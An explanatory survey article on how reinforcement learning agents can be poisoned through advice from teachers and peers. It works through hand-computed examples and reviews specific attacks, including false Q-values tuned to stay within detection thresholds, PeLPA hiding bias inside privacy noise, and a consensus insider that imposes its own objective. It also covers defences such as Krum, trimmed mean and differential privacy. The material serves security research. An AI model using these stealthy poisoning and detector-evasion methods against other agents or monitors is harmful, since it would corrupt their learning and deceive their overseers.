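# Adversarial Manipulation of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Shared Advice

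## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, and where advice enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that produce the most reward. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castagna, 2025) lists applications in robotics, finance, traffic control, mobile networks, medical decision support and language processing.

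Trial and error takes a long time and can be expensive or dangerous in the physical world, so designers often let an agent take advice while it learns. An adviser, which may be a person or another agent, can recommend an action, estimate how good a situation is, report something the learner cannot observe, or judge which of two behaviours was better. Good advice speeds up learning, but the learner usually cannot check what it receives. Whoever controls the adviser, or the path between adviser and learner, can exploit that. Adversarial manipulation is the deliberate use of this weakness to make the learner perform badly or behave in a way that suits the attacker.

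### The Markov decision process

Nearly all research on the subject builds on one mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). It describes a sequence of choices with five components, (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states, the situations in which the agent may find itself.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- P holds the transition probabilities: P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.
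- R is the reward function: R(s, a) is the reward to expect for taking action a in state s.
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every further step of delay.

At each step the agent receives the current state, picks an action, and gets back a reward and a new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats anything the agent cannot change at will as outside the agent and therefore part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors and the machinery that computes its reward, even when they are all inside the robot's casing. An attacker can therefore tamper with any of these parts without changing the agent's own program.

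A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return, G, is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. An agent that had the Q-values of the best possible policy could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state. The agent usually starts without knowing P or R, so it has to estimate the Q-values from experience.

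### A junction, and one update by hand

An agent at a junction can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one complete run of the task. Going right leads down a corridor, where the agent gets no reward for three steps and a reward of 2 on the fourth, and then the episode ends. The return for going right, measured from the junction, is 0 + γ·0 + γ²·0 + γ³·2, or 2γ³. At γ = 0.9 this is 1.458, so right is the better choice, but with a small enough γ, left would be better.

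Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest ways to find this out. The agent keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step it corrects the estimate for the pair it has just tried:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "becomes". The reward just received is r, the state just reached is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′ (zero if the episode has ended). The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, the agent's latest evidence of what the action is worth. The bracket is the difference between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference to correct. The agent also takes a random action with a small probability ε, so that it does not settle on its choices too early.

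Let every estimate start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and label the three corridor squares C1, C2 and C3. On the first trip to the right nothing changes until the last step, from C3, which pays 2. The estimate there rises to 0 + 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1. On the second trip the agent moves from C2 to C3 and receives no reward, yet the estimate for C2 still changes:

0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.45

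All of that increase comes from the agent's own earlier estimate for C3. Value spreads backwards in this way, one square per trip. On the fourth trip it reaches the junction, and the estimate for going right becomes 0.09. That estimate doesn't exceed 1 until the ninth trip. If the agent has meanwhile learned that going left gives a reward of 1, it will rate the worse route higher until then, even without an attacker.

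Advice can reduce the number of trips an agent needs to learn. Suppose an adviser supplies the correct value for C1, 1.62, before the agent sets out. The first trip then sets the junction's entry to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.62 = 0.729, which the unaided agent reaches on its seventh trip. The update would process a false value in the same way, because it does not depend on where a value came from.

### Tables and networks

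The agent at the junction is a tabular learner. It stores five separate numbers, two for the junction and one for each corridor square, and updating one leaves the other four unchanged. A table is impractical when the state is, say, a camera image, so designers use function approximation instead, usually a neural network whose shared parameters produce the Q-values for all states. Adjusting those parameters to correct the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for many others. Castagna observes that this lets a deep network apply what it has learned to similar situations, but that it needs much more data.

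Using a network instead of a table can help or hinder an attacker. A false value in a table spreads only along the routes the agent travels, whereas in a network it can also shift the estimates for states that resemble the one attacked. But uncorrupted experience spreads through a network too, and may move the false estimate back toward the correct value. Many deep learners also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they repeatedly sample for training, so one corrupted record can affect many updates.

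Tabular Q-learning provably converges on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. Q-learning with neural networks has no such general guarantee. Even the tabular proof applies only to the MDP that the agent's inputs describe, so an agent with corrupted inputs can converge on values that are wrong for its actual environment.

### What the model takes for granted

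Four assumptions matter for what follows. The first is that the agent observes its true state. If a faulty or compromised sensor reports C3 when the agent is in C2, the agent chooses its action for the wrong square and records what it learns under the wrong entry. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume accurate observations during training, and that this assumption often fails in practice. The partially observable MDP extends the model to allow for incomplete or noisy observations, but it assigns each observation a fixed probability, and an attacker who chooses errors for their effect need not follow those probabilities.

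The model also assumes that transitions are stable and depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents the second assumption, the Markov property, as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. Other agents easily violate both assumptions. If another agent operates a gate in the corridor and changes its habits from week to week, going right from the junction has no single set of consequences for the learning agent to learn.

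The agent also treats the reward as a faithful measure of what its designer wants. The textbook chapter says that designers must choose rewards with care, and gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and so learns to capture them even at the cost of the game. That warning concerns honest mistakes in setting the reward. The reward must also reach the agent as the designer set it, a condition that normally goes unstated.

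Finally, γ stays constant. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) groups γ with α and ε as internal parameters that an adviser may adjust, for instance by raising ε when an agent keeps repeating itself. Adjusting γ is riskier than adjusting the other two because it can alter which policy is best. Changing α or ε mainly affects how quickly and reliably the agent finds the best policy.

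### Where advice enters the loop

Bignold and colleagues write that "we assume the agent knows that advice is coming, what it means". The agent could instead treat the adviser as part of the environment and learn from experience what its signals are worth, but they reject this as an unnecessary handicap, since an agent advised to go "left" would first have to learn what the word means. Building in this knowledge makes advised learning fast, but it also creates much of the danger, because the designer has decided in advance how the agent will respond to a signal that somebody else controls.

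Their review of the field identifies three places inside the agent where outside information can act: the reward it uses, its internal processing, and its choice of action. Messages add another, the observation itself. At the junction the main forms of advice would look like this:

| Form of advice | Example at the junction | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended action | "Go right" | Replaces or sways the choice of a |
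| Q-value | "C1 is worth 1.62" | Changes a stored estimate, and through it later targets, or sways the choice of a |
| Message | "The corridor is clear" | Becomes part of the observed state s |
| Judgement of one action | "Good", after a right turn | Adds to the reward r |
| Preference between two runs | "The run to the right was better" | Helps to fit the reward function that supplies r, or trains the policy directly |

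In teacher-student research, advice most often takes the form of recommended actions. Of the fourteen such studies that Castagna tabulates, nine pass on actions, four pass on Q-values, two pass on recorded experience and one passes on rewards (two of the studies combine two forms). The teacher can usually intervene only a limited number of times, and the student chooses its own actions the rest of the time. *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning* (2023) defines a function H(s) that equals 1 in states where the teacher gives advice and 0 elsewhere. The student always takes the teacher's action in states where H(s) equals 1. The same paper counts advice as beneficial if the action leads to more reward than the student's own choice would have. This must mean reward over the whole run, because "go right" earns nothing at first and would otherwise count as bad advice.

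A recommended action changes what the agent experiences, but the reward and next state that follow are still real. A Q-value affects learning more directly, since it can substitute for experience the agent has never had. Recorded experience, meaning another agent's log of states, actions, rewards and next states, has a still more direct effect, because the learner may use the whole record in its updates as if it were its own experience. The effect also depends on how long the learner keeps the advice. Bignold and colleagues distinguish learners that discard a piece of advice after using it from learners that store it and consult it again. In the second kind, one false piece of advice can keep affecting the learner long after the adviser has left.

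Agents often exchange messages when several work together and each observes only part of the environment. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) models an agent's observation as what it perceives of the environment followed by the messages it has received, and the policy takes both together as input. The agents have often learned for themselves what to send and how to respond, so a person reading the messages may not be able to tell a false one from a true one.

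Human judgements reach the agent through the reward. In the experiments in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a person marks an action as good or bad, and the software converts the mark into extra reward for a Q-learning agent. Developers of language models more often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model on many such comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, much of what the model learns about good behaviour comes from these advisers, and there may be no separate reward from the environment to check their judgements against.

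### How attacks differ

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits one step of interaction into four exchanges, each of which an attacker may corrupt. Changing the state itself affects what the agent observes, the reward and the next state. Changing the observation affects only the agent's choice of action. Changing the action on its way to the environment affects the reward and the next state, and changing the reward affects only the number that the agent receives. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) points out that a false observation alters the future only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas a change to the environment's dynamics alters everything that comes after it. This holds for an agent that has finished learning, but a false observation can harm one that is still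 learning even when it chooses the right action, because it then updates the wrong estimate.

An attacker can also compromise either the adviser or the advice channel, which is any path by which another party's information reaches the learner's decisions or updates. The same lie can arrive either way, but a digital signature helps only against tampering on the channel, because it proves who sent a message, not whether the message is true. Standen and colleagues also distinguish attackers who intercept and alter existing messages from those who inject new ones. The most permissive assumption is the Byzantine agent, a participant that may send anything, including a different lie to each recipient. Researchers usually limit how many sources are bad. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) assumes that the attacker can rewrite some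 of the messages arbitrarily and that the victim does not know which ones. It justifies this limit on the grounds that an attacker could hardly corrupt most of the messages unnoticed. That is plausible when the senders are independent, but much less so when every message passes through one server.

*MESA* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents, distinguishes a channel's criticality (how much damage false content sent through it would do) from its exposure (whether a particular attacker can send false content through it). An experiment that gives the attacker access to a channel measures its criticality but provides little evidence about its exposure.

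The literature divides attacks by when they happen. Poisoning corrupts what an agent learns from, so that the learned policy is worse or serves the attacker. A test-time attack deceives an agent whose policy is already fixed. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that attackers cannot always access the training process, which is one reason to study test-time attacks separately. For human feedback, the training data is the natural target, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attacks on preference judgements that people have already supplied. The line between training and use is less firm than it once was. The 2024 survey excludes reward corruption from its account of robustness on the grounds that agents use rewards only in training. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward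 Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that keep adapting to rewards after deployment and so remain vulnerable to false ones.

Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Wu and colleagues use the standard terms: a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the victim's model, a black-box attacker has no knowledge of its internals, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks* argues that complete knowledge of a deployed policy is unrealistic. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes a great deal of knowledge, and defends this as a security audit that can expose weaknesses a milder test would miss. Both positions are reasonable, but a white-box success rate is then closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of real attacks. Keeping the policy and environment secret may also protect the victim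 less than it seems to. McMahan and colleagues prove that, against a victim with a fixed policy, the attacker's problem is itself an MDP, in which the attacker's actions are the changes it may make. An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the policy, but can watch and interfere, can therefore learn a good attack by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Papers rarely use the same units for the attack budget, the total change that an attacker may make. *Vulnerability Analysis* counts compromised agents and picks them at random, so that a lucky choice of victim does not inflate the result. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning* corrupts the reward in a set fraction of time steps. Standen and colleagues track how far each message moves from the original, how many messages change at once and how often the attacker strikes. A defence against tiny changes to every input may give no protection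 against unlimited changes to a few, and vice versa.

Larger and more frequent changes are also easier to detect. McMahan and colleagues model stealth as a set of permitted changes at each exchange, and this set may depend on what has happened so far. For instance, an altered camera image might have to look much like the real one. Their results hold for whatever set the analyst specifies, but they don't establish whether a real monitor would miss those changes.

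Attackers also have different goals, which McMahan and colleagues express as a reward function for the attacker. An attacker who wants to do damage receives the negative of the victim's reward. One who wants to impose a target policy, a behaviour the attacker has chosen, receives 1 each time the victim's action matches that policy and 0 otherwise. At the junction, the two goals coincide if the target is "go left": the victim loses 0.458, the gap between 1.458 and 1, which is the most it can lose from an attack that only changes its choice there. The goals would differ if a third route, worth 1.4, led past the attacker's toll booth. An attacker who wanted the toll would steer the agent onto that route, and the agent would lose only 0.058, so someone watching its total reward would have little reason to suspect an attack.

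## False advice from a teacher: recommended actions and value estimates

A teacher may give bad advice unintentionally because it is only half trained or has learned a slightly different task. These mistakes aren't selected to harm the student, so some do no damage, and a few even help by leading the student to try something new. A hostile teacher chooses the errors that harm the student most, and it can give good advice until the student has come to rely on it. An experiment with an unintentionally bad teacher is therefore a weaker test than one with a hostile teacher.

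### Recovering from bad recommendations

A learner can protect itself by gradually relying less on its teacher. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) does this with ADMIRAL-DM, an algorithm for several agents that learn at the same time, each with at most one adviser. At every step, an agent takes the recommended action with probability ε′, a random action with probability ε, and otherwise the action it currently rates highest. Both probabilities shrink during training, and once ε′ reaches zero, the agent learns from the environment alone.

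The paper proves that the agents' Q-values then converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. This holds for any adviser, even an adversarial one, because unlimited later experience outweighs a finite amount of bad advice. However, the proof requires the agents to keep trying every action in every state. It also requires any equilibrium they meet while learning to be a global optimum or a saddle point, which is a strong requirement for a realistic game. The theorem does not limit how long recovery takes.

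The experiments give some idea of how long recovery from bad advice takes. The researchers used Pommerman, a game in which players lay bombs to eliminate each other, and supplied four advisers that ranged from good to random. Their agent played 100,000 games against an ordinary learner, and the adviser's influence fell to zero at the halfway point. With the random adviser, the agent lost at first and recovered as the influence waned. Recovery took longer when the agent gave the adviser more weight at the start. In one set of runs with heavy early reliance, the agent was improving but had not made up its accumulated losses after 300,000 games. The theorem covers hostile advisers, but this experiment did not test any. A hostile adviser could do more harm than a random one, for example by steering the agent into blasts that end the game before it has learned much.

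Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues also suggest trying out an adviser before training begins. They measure the reward that agents collect with its help, and set the starting value of ε′ by where that score falls between a random adviser's score and the highest possible:

ε′ = (adviser's score − random adviser's score) / (highest possible score − random adviser's score)

In a small maze, one adviser scored 1,700 and a random one scored 930, out of a maximum of 3,800. The formula gives 0.27, which the researchers rounded up to 0.3. This test is a sensible way to screen out incompetent advisers, but a hostile adviser could pass it by giving good advice during the trial and bad advice afterwards.

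### A teacher whose lies cost nothing at first

*Poisoning Attack for Inter-agent Transfer Learning* (Cheng and Li, 2021) studies a teacher that deliberately deceives a single student. The attacker solves an optimisation problem to choose its recommendations, and Cheng and Li found that it could significantly affect the student's performance under three models of how the student asks for advice. *Peer Learning* (Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacker's aim as lowering the student's long-term reward without changing its immediate reward.

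That constraint makes the lie hard to notice. Suppose the agent in the corridor could also turn back. At C1, walking on and turning back both give a reward of 0, so a student that judges its teacher by the next reward cannot tell good advice from bad. But because of later rewards, walking on is worth 1.62, while turning back is worth 0.9 × 1.458, or 1.31. A student with accurate Q-values could detect the loss of 0.31, but a beginner, the kind of student that needs advice, could not if its estimates were all zero.

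Derstroff and colleagues tested a defence against this attack. In peer learning, several agents train from scratch, each in its own copy of the same task. An agent asks all the others what they would do in its current state, then picks one of the suggestions or its own choice, with a higher probability for those it rates more highly. The ratings combine three sources:

- the agent's own Q-value for the suggested action;
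- a record of how well each peer's past suggestions turned out, counting both the reward and the estimated value of the state that followed;
- the same record pooled across the whole group.

Counting the value of the next state is what gives the agent a chance against this attacker, because the next reward alone reveals nothing.

The test took place in a square room, where agents received a reward only when they reached a goal at the edge. One adversary always recommended moving away from the goal. The other agents learned to ignore the adversary and still outperformed an agent that trained alone. The ratings seem to be useful mainly as protection against adversaries. In groups without one, choosing among the suggestions at random worked about as well as using the ratings. Random choice earned an average reward of 68 in a smaller room and 69 in a larger one, compared with 72 and 58 for rated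 suggestions.

An adversary that always lies is also the easiest kind to identify. The researchers set the learning rate for each peer's record at 0.99, so the record depends almost entirely on the last suggestion the agent followed from that peer. The agent can therefore quickly notice when a peer gets better or worse. But an adversary could also restore its standing with one good suggestion, a strategy the experiment did not include.

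### Is a Q-value safer than a recommendation?

Some researchers prefer agents to share Q-values because, unlike a false recommendation, a false Q-value doesn't directly impair the student's performance. The student can weigh a Q-value against its own estimate before acting, whereas following a recommendation commits it to an action. This reasoning holds for the current step but leaves out the updates that follow.

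Suppose the agent at the junction has finished learning and correctly values left at 1 and right at 1.458. If it follows a false recommendation to go left, it receives 0.458 less on that run. But the reward of 1 it receives is real, so its estimate for left stays at 1 and its estimate for right does not change. On the next run without advice, it goes right again.

Now suppose that the teacher lets the agent go right but reports that C1 is worth nothing, and the agent uses this figure in its target. With α = 0.5, the estimate for going right becomes:

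1.458 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0 − 1.458) = 0.729

Left now looks better, so the agent will go left until a random action sends it right. If it acts at random one time in ten, and half of those actions are to the right, it will go left about 19 times first. It loses 0.458 on each of those runs, so one false value leads to a total loss of 8.7. One trip to the right without false advice then raises the estimate to 1.09, just enough to correct the policy. If the teacher repeats the false value during that trip, the estimate falls to 0.36 instead.

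The agent can tolerate small errors in a teacher's Q-values. Even if it simply adopted the teacher's value for C1, it would still rank right above left as long as that value was above about 1.11. A recommended action has no such margin, because "go left" is wrong however slight the misjudgement behind it. Q-values may therefore be safer than recommended actions when the teacher is honest but imprecise, and more dangerous when the teacher is hostile.

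False recommendations can do lasting harm too. A beginner that a teacher always sends left never sees the end of the corridor. What it learns is accurate but includes nothing about the better route, so after the teacher has gone it will keep going left until it explores. The harm also depends on the learning rule. Q-learning's target always uses the best next action, so a bad recommendation doesn't affect it. ADMIRAL-DM uses the next action that the agent is going to take, which may be the adviser's. On a square just before the junction, the Q-learning target would be 0.9 × 1.458, or 1.31. Under ADMIRAL-DM, with advice to go left, it would be 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. This error comes from the agent's own estimate for a poor action, and later updates can correct it once the advice stops.

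### Lies within the normal range

Lei (2024), in *A Study on Learning Knowledge-based Security in Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack on the target itself. A group of agents with neural networks learn the same task at the same time. After each step, an agent sends its new state s′ to the others, and each replies with its Q-values for that state. The agent averages the n replies and puts the result in its target:

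target = r + γ max [ (1/n) Σ Qⱼ(s′, a) ]

One member of the group is malicious. It learns the task like the rest and asks for advice itself, which shows it how much the agents' estimates vary. From these replies it calculates a standard deviation, σ. (Lei calls this quantity a variance, but the formula takes the square root.) When another agent asks for advice, the malicious one reports

false value = own estimate + βσ, with β between −2 and 2.

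The attacker only needs the victim to send its state, which the victim already does when it asks for advice. The attacker doesn't need access to any agent's sensors or rewards.

Lei chose the range of β for stealth. If honest estimates follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so a false value inside that range should be hard to distinguish from an honest one. This is plausible for a single report, but a value at the edge of the range is more extreme than about 95% of honest ones, and an honest agent would rarely give such values repeatedly on the same side of the mean. A monitor that kept a history of each adviser's reports would be more likely to catch the attack than one that checked each report separately.

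The printed formula for the attacked target raises another question. It averages the other agents' values, then adds the malicious value whole:

target = r + γ max [ (1/n) Σ Qⱼ(s′, a) + Qₘ(s′, a) ]

Here Qₘ is the malicious agent's report. Even if every agent, including the malicious one, truthfully valued the next state at 1.62, this formula would put it at 3.24. With Lei's discount factor of 0.85, each update would in effect multiply the next state's value by 1.7, and the agents' estimates would grow without limit as long as they rose together.

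The accompanying text describes the step as a simple mean, and the results suggest that the program did calculate one. Lei found that the attack weakened as the group grew. One attacker among ten agents made a cleaning task take about 11% more steps, compared with 57% to 59% more in groups of four. Averaging would produce this kind of decline because it divides the attacker's contribution by the number of agents, whereas adding the full value would not reduce it. With five attackers among ten agents, the increase was over 60%.

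If the program did average the agents' estimates, a single attacker among four agents could shift the mean by at most half a standard deviation. That is enough to matter early in training, when the estimates differ widely. A bias repeated at every step can also accumulate along a route.

### Two defences and a missing comparison

Lei tested the attack against two standard ways of combining reports when some may be false. Both need an assumed number of attackers, f. Krum keeps only one of the n reports, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f nearest neighbours. Trimmed mean takes each number in the reports separately, drops the f highest and f lowest values, and averages the rest.

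Suppose three honest agents value an action at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7, and an attacker reports 3.0. The plain average is 1.95. Trimmed mean drops 1.5 and 3.0 and gives 1.65, while Krum picks 1.7. Both are much closer to the honest average of 1.6. If the attacker instead stays within two standard deviations and reports 1.76, the plain average is 1.64. Trimmed mean still gives 1.65, slightly further from the honest average than with no defence, because it removes both the false report and the honest 1.5 that was offsetting it. Krum picks 1.6, which matches the honest average here, but in general it gives up the benefit of combining several agents' knowledge.

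Lei used three tasks, each in a small and a large version. In the cleaning task, agents collect piles of rubbish in a grid with obstacles. In the routing task, they look for a route to a goal, and rewards are rarer. In the traffic task, they control the lights at four or six simulated intersections. The table gives the increase in steps for cleaning and routing and the loss of total reward for traffic, relative to runs with neither an attacker nor a defence.

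| Task | Attack, no defence | Attack with Krum | Attack with trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, small | 57.40% | 154.33% | 197.75% |
| Cleaning, large | 58.76% | 108.92% | 52.86% |
| Routing, small | 148.59% | 142.78% | 88.43% |
| Routing, large | 91.16% | 73.50% | 86.80% |
| Traffic, small | 22.19% | 17.72% | 18.53% |
| Traffic, large | 24.12% | 8.01% | 10.29% |

The table shows that the attack did less damage with a defence than without one in nine of the twelve defended cases. Some of these improvements were slight, but Krum cut the loss in the large traffic task by two thirds, and trimmed mean reduced the increase in the small routing task from 149% to 88%. Lei concludes that the defences were ineffective and that the attack did more damage with them than without, but the table supports this only in the other three cases, all in the cleaning task.

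Even the three bad results do not show that the attack overcame the defences, because the table has no figures for a defended group without an attacker. In a group of four, Krum makes each agent learn from a single report and trimmed mean leaves it with two, so either defence could slow learning even when every agent is honest. If Krum alone doubled the number of steps in the small cleaning task, it would account for most of the 154%, but the reported results are also consistent with Krum not slowing learning at all and the attack becoming much more harmful.

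Lei also tested two simpler attacks, one that adds random noise to the observed state and one that reverses the sign of the reward. Lei's own attack did more damage than either in all six settings. This ranking may not hold in general, because the three attacks change different quantities and Lei did not give them a common attack budget.

### Lies inside privacy noise

Sharing advice within a group can also expose private information, since Q-values can reveal where an agent has been or what it was rewarded for. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to whatever an agent shares, so that a recipient cannot confidently work out the original. A 2023 attack called PeLPA (privacy-exploiting localized poisoning attack) exploits this protection to attack the group.

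A detector can compare each Q-value an adviser sends with a historical norm and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than a threshold, τ. When every adviser adds noise for privacy, honest values often exceed this threshold too, so the operator multiplies it by a factor κ > 1 to avoid constant false alarms. An attacker can then send false values that differ from the norm by between τ and κτ without being detected. Stronger privacy requires more noise and therefore a higher threshold, which allows larger false values to go undetected.

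An honest adviser draws its noise from a distribution centred on zero. The attacker draws from one with a different centre, so that its errors push in a chosen direction instead of cancelling out. PeLPA sets the size of this shift separately for each request:

1. The attacker starts with its own Q-values for the victim's state and a poisoning level of zero.
2. It raises the level by one and calculates how far to shift the noise. A higher level means a larger shift.
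3. It adds shifted noise to the Q-value of each action, and draws again whenever the result falls outside the range of possible rewards.
4. It looks up the action that the victim currently rates highest. If the false value for that action is below the victim's own, it sends the false values. Otherwise it returns to step 2, unless the level has passed a fixed cap, in which case it sends what it has.

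The attacker thus aims for the smallest distortion that makes the victim's preferred action look worse. Step 4 assumes a well-informed attacker who knows the victim's current Q-values as well as its state.

The PeLPA experiments used a grid world where agents try to reach a goal and avoid obstacles. The agents shared advice under a variant of BRNES, a system for exchanging experience among robots. In a ten-by-ten grid with ten agents, the average number of steps to the goal after 5,000 episodes was 7.52 without attackers, 11.33 when 20% of the agents were attackers (a 50.69% increase), and 12.36 when 40% were (a 64.41% increase). The first two attackers added 3.8 steps, and the next two added about one more. All the runs included privacy noise, so unlike Lei's table, this comparison isolates the effect of the attackers. The damage is large considering that each agent gave its own estimate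 a weight of 0.9 and the average of all the advice a weight of only 0.1.

The evidence that PeLPA escapes detection is weaker. In the experiments, the original threshold τ was 100 and the widened one was 100,000, but the attack keeps its false values within the range of rewards, which ran from −1.5 to 10. Two values in that range differ by at most 11.5, so if the historical norm also lay within it, the detector would never have raised an alarm even at the original threshold. In a separate test on 100 random numbers, the attack with a widened threshold did increase the error without increasing the number of values that the detector flagged. The grid experiments show that biased advice slows learning, but they don't show that the attack would evade a detector strict enough to flag values within the reward range.

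### The agent that never updates

The attacks so far require the attacker to choose a lie, but in a group that reaches agreement by repeated averaging, an agent can take control just by ignoring what the others send. Suppose agents A and B have correctly learned that going right at the junction is worth 1.458, while agent C's estimate is 0.5. In every round, each agent is supposed to replace its value with the average of all three. If C complies, all three agents reach (1.458 + 1.458 + 0.5) / 3 = 1.139 after one round and stay there. This is too low, but it is above 1, so the group still goes right.

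If C keeps its value at 0.5 and the others continue to average, they move towards it in every round:

| Round | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.458 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.139 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.926 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.517 | 0.5 |

Each round removes a third of the remaining gap. After the second round, A and B rate going right below 1 and switch to going left. A larger group only delays this outcome. With 99 honest agents and one that never updates, each round removes a hundredth of the remaining gap, so the gap halves about every 69 rounds.

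Honest agents would normally keep learning between rounds, and their experience pulls them back towards the truth by an amount that depends on the learning rate α. Suppose A and B each correct their value towards 1.458 before every round of averaging. With α = 0.5 they settle at 0.979, with α = 0.1 at 0.660, and with α = 0.01 at 0.519. Convergence proofs require α to shrink, so the honest agents' experience gradually loses its influence while the averaging continues at full strength.

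Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) proved in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this can happen in a full learning algorithm. Each agent in their model sees only its own reward, but the group aims to maximise the average reward of all its members. Every agent therefore maintains two estimates, one of the team's average reward and one of the value of each state. It updates both from experience, sends their parameters to its neighbours, and then replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. It also uses the two estimates to improve its policy.

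The adversary follows the same procedure, except that it learns from a reward of its own choosing and skips the averaging. Figura and colleagues show that, for any fixed policy, the parameters of all the agents converge with probability one to the solution of two equations in which the only reward is the adversary's. The honest agents use the resulting estimates to improve their policies, so they end up maximising the adversary's objective while still following an algorithm meant to serve the team. The adversary thus achieves one of the attackers' goals described earlier, imposing its own reward function on the whole group, without knowing the others' rewards or parameters.

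The theorem assumes exactly one adversary, which sends the same values to all its neighbours, and a communication network that is connected on average over time. The estimates must be linear functions of features all the agents share, so the proof does not cover deep neural networks. The learning rates must also shrink, as in the calculation above. Two adversaries with different objectives would pull the group in different directions, and the theorem does not establish what the outcome would be.

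An agent whose averaging step failed because of a software fault would do about as much damage as a hostile adviser, because the group would still adopt the faulty agent's private objective. A hostile adviser, however, can choose where the group ends up. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) extends the idea of a malicious insider to groups of language models, with an attacker that learns which messages best delay agreement.

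Figura and colleagues present their result as a reason to develop more resilient algorithms. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) tries to develop one that lets honest agents learn near-optimal policies while adversaries remain in the group. It points out that filtering what the adversaries send can solve only part of the problem, because they also act in the shared environment and change the states other agents encounter. Honest agents struggle to defend against this because they do not know one another's policies.

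## Choosing, weighting and filtering advisers

Krum and trimmed mean act on a batch of reports that has already arrived, without using each sender's past reliability. An advisee can also choose which advisers to ask, limit how much any answer changes its own estimate, or learn from an adviser's record that the opposite of the advice is usually right.

### Adding noise to the choice of adviser

Choosing among advisers is a bandit problem: the learner faces the same options again and again, and discovers what each is worth only by trying it. An advisee that always asks whoever has the best record is easy to exploit, because a liar that gets slightly ahead receives every request. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning*, make the choice partly random. Their students select teachers by past rewards, and the method adds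 noise to those rewards first. The amount of noise follows from the formal definition of differential privacy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ Ω] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ Ω]

Here M is a randomized procedure, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one record, and Ω is any set of outcomes. The privacy budget ε is separate from the exploration rate, which uses the same symbol. At a budget of 0.1, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.105. The Laplace mechanism achieves this by adding noise with scale Δ/ε, where the sensitivity Δ is the most that one record can change the result.

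Differential privacy limits how much any one record can reveal by limiting its influence on the trained model, which also limits the damage one false record can do. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, measure how far a trained model is from the attacker's goal, where zero means the attack fully succeeded. They proved that if the attacker changes k records, the expected distance is still at least e^(−kε) times its value with clean data, where ε is the privacy parameter and smaller values mean stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, the attacker must therefore change at least seven records to halve the distance. With fifty false records the guarantee gives very little protection, since it allows the distance to fall below 1% of its original value. In their experiments, private learners resisted better than the bound requires, but attacks still worked once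 they changed enough records.

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Its method adds noise during training and can certify that a policy will keep at least half its performance with up to 7% of the data poisoned. An earlier method could certify this only with up to 0.008% poisoned.

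Both results limit the effect of a few false records, but an adviser may control its entire record. *More Than Privacy* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2020), a survey by the group that proposed the selection method, describes a student that receives a recommended action from each neighbour and then picks an adviser at random, with odds based on the reward histories that the neighbours provide. The survey's text uses the exponential mechanism for this step, but its summary table and the original paper name the Laplace mechanism. Under the exponential mechanism, the chance of picking an adviser with score q is proportional to exp(εq / 2Δ).

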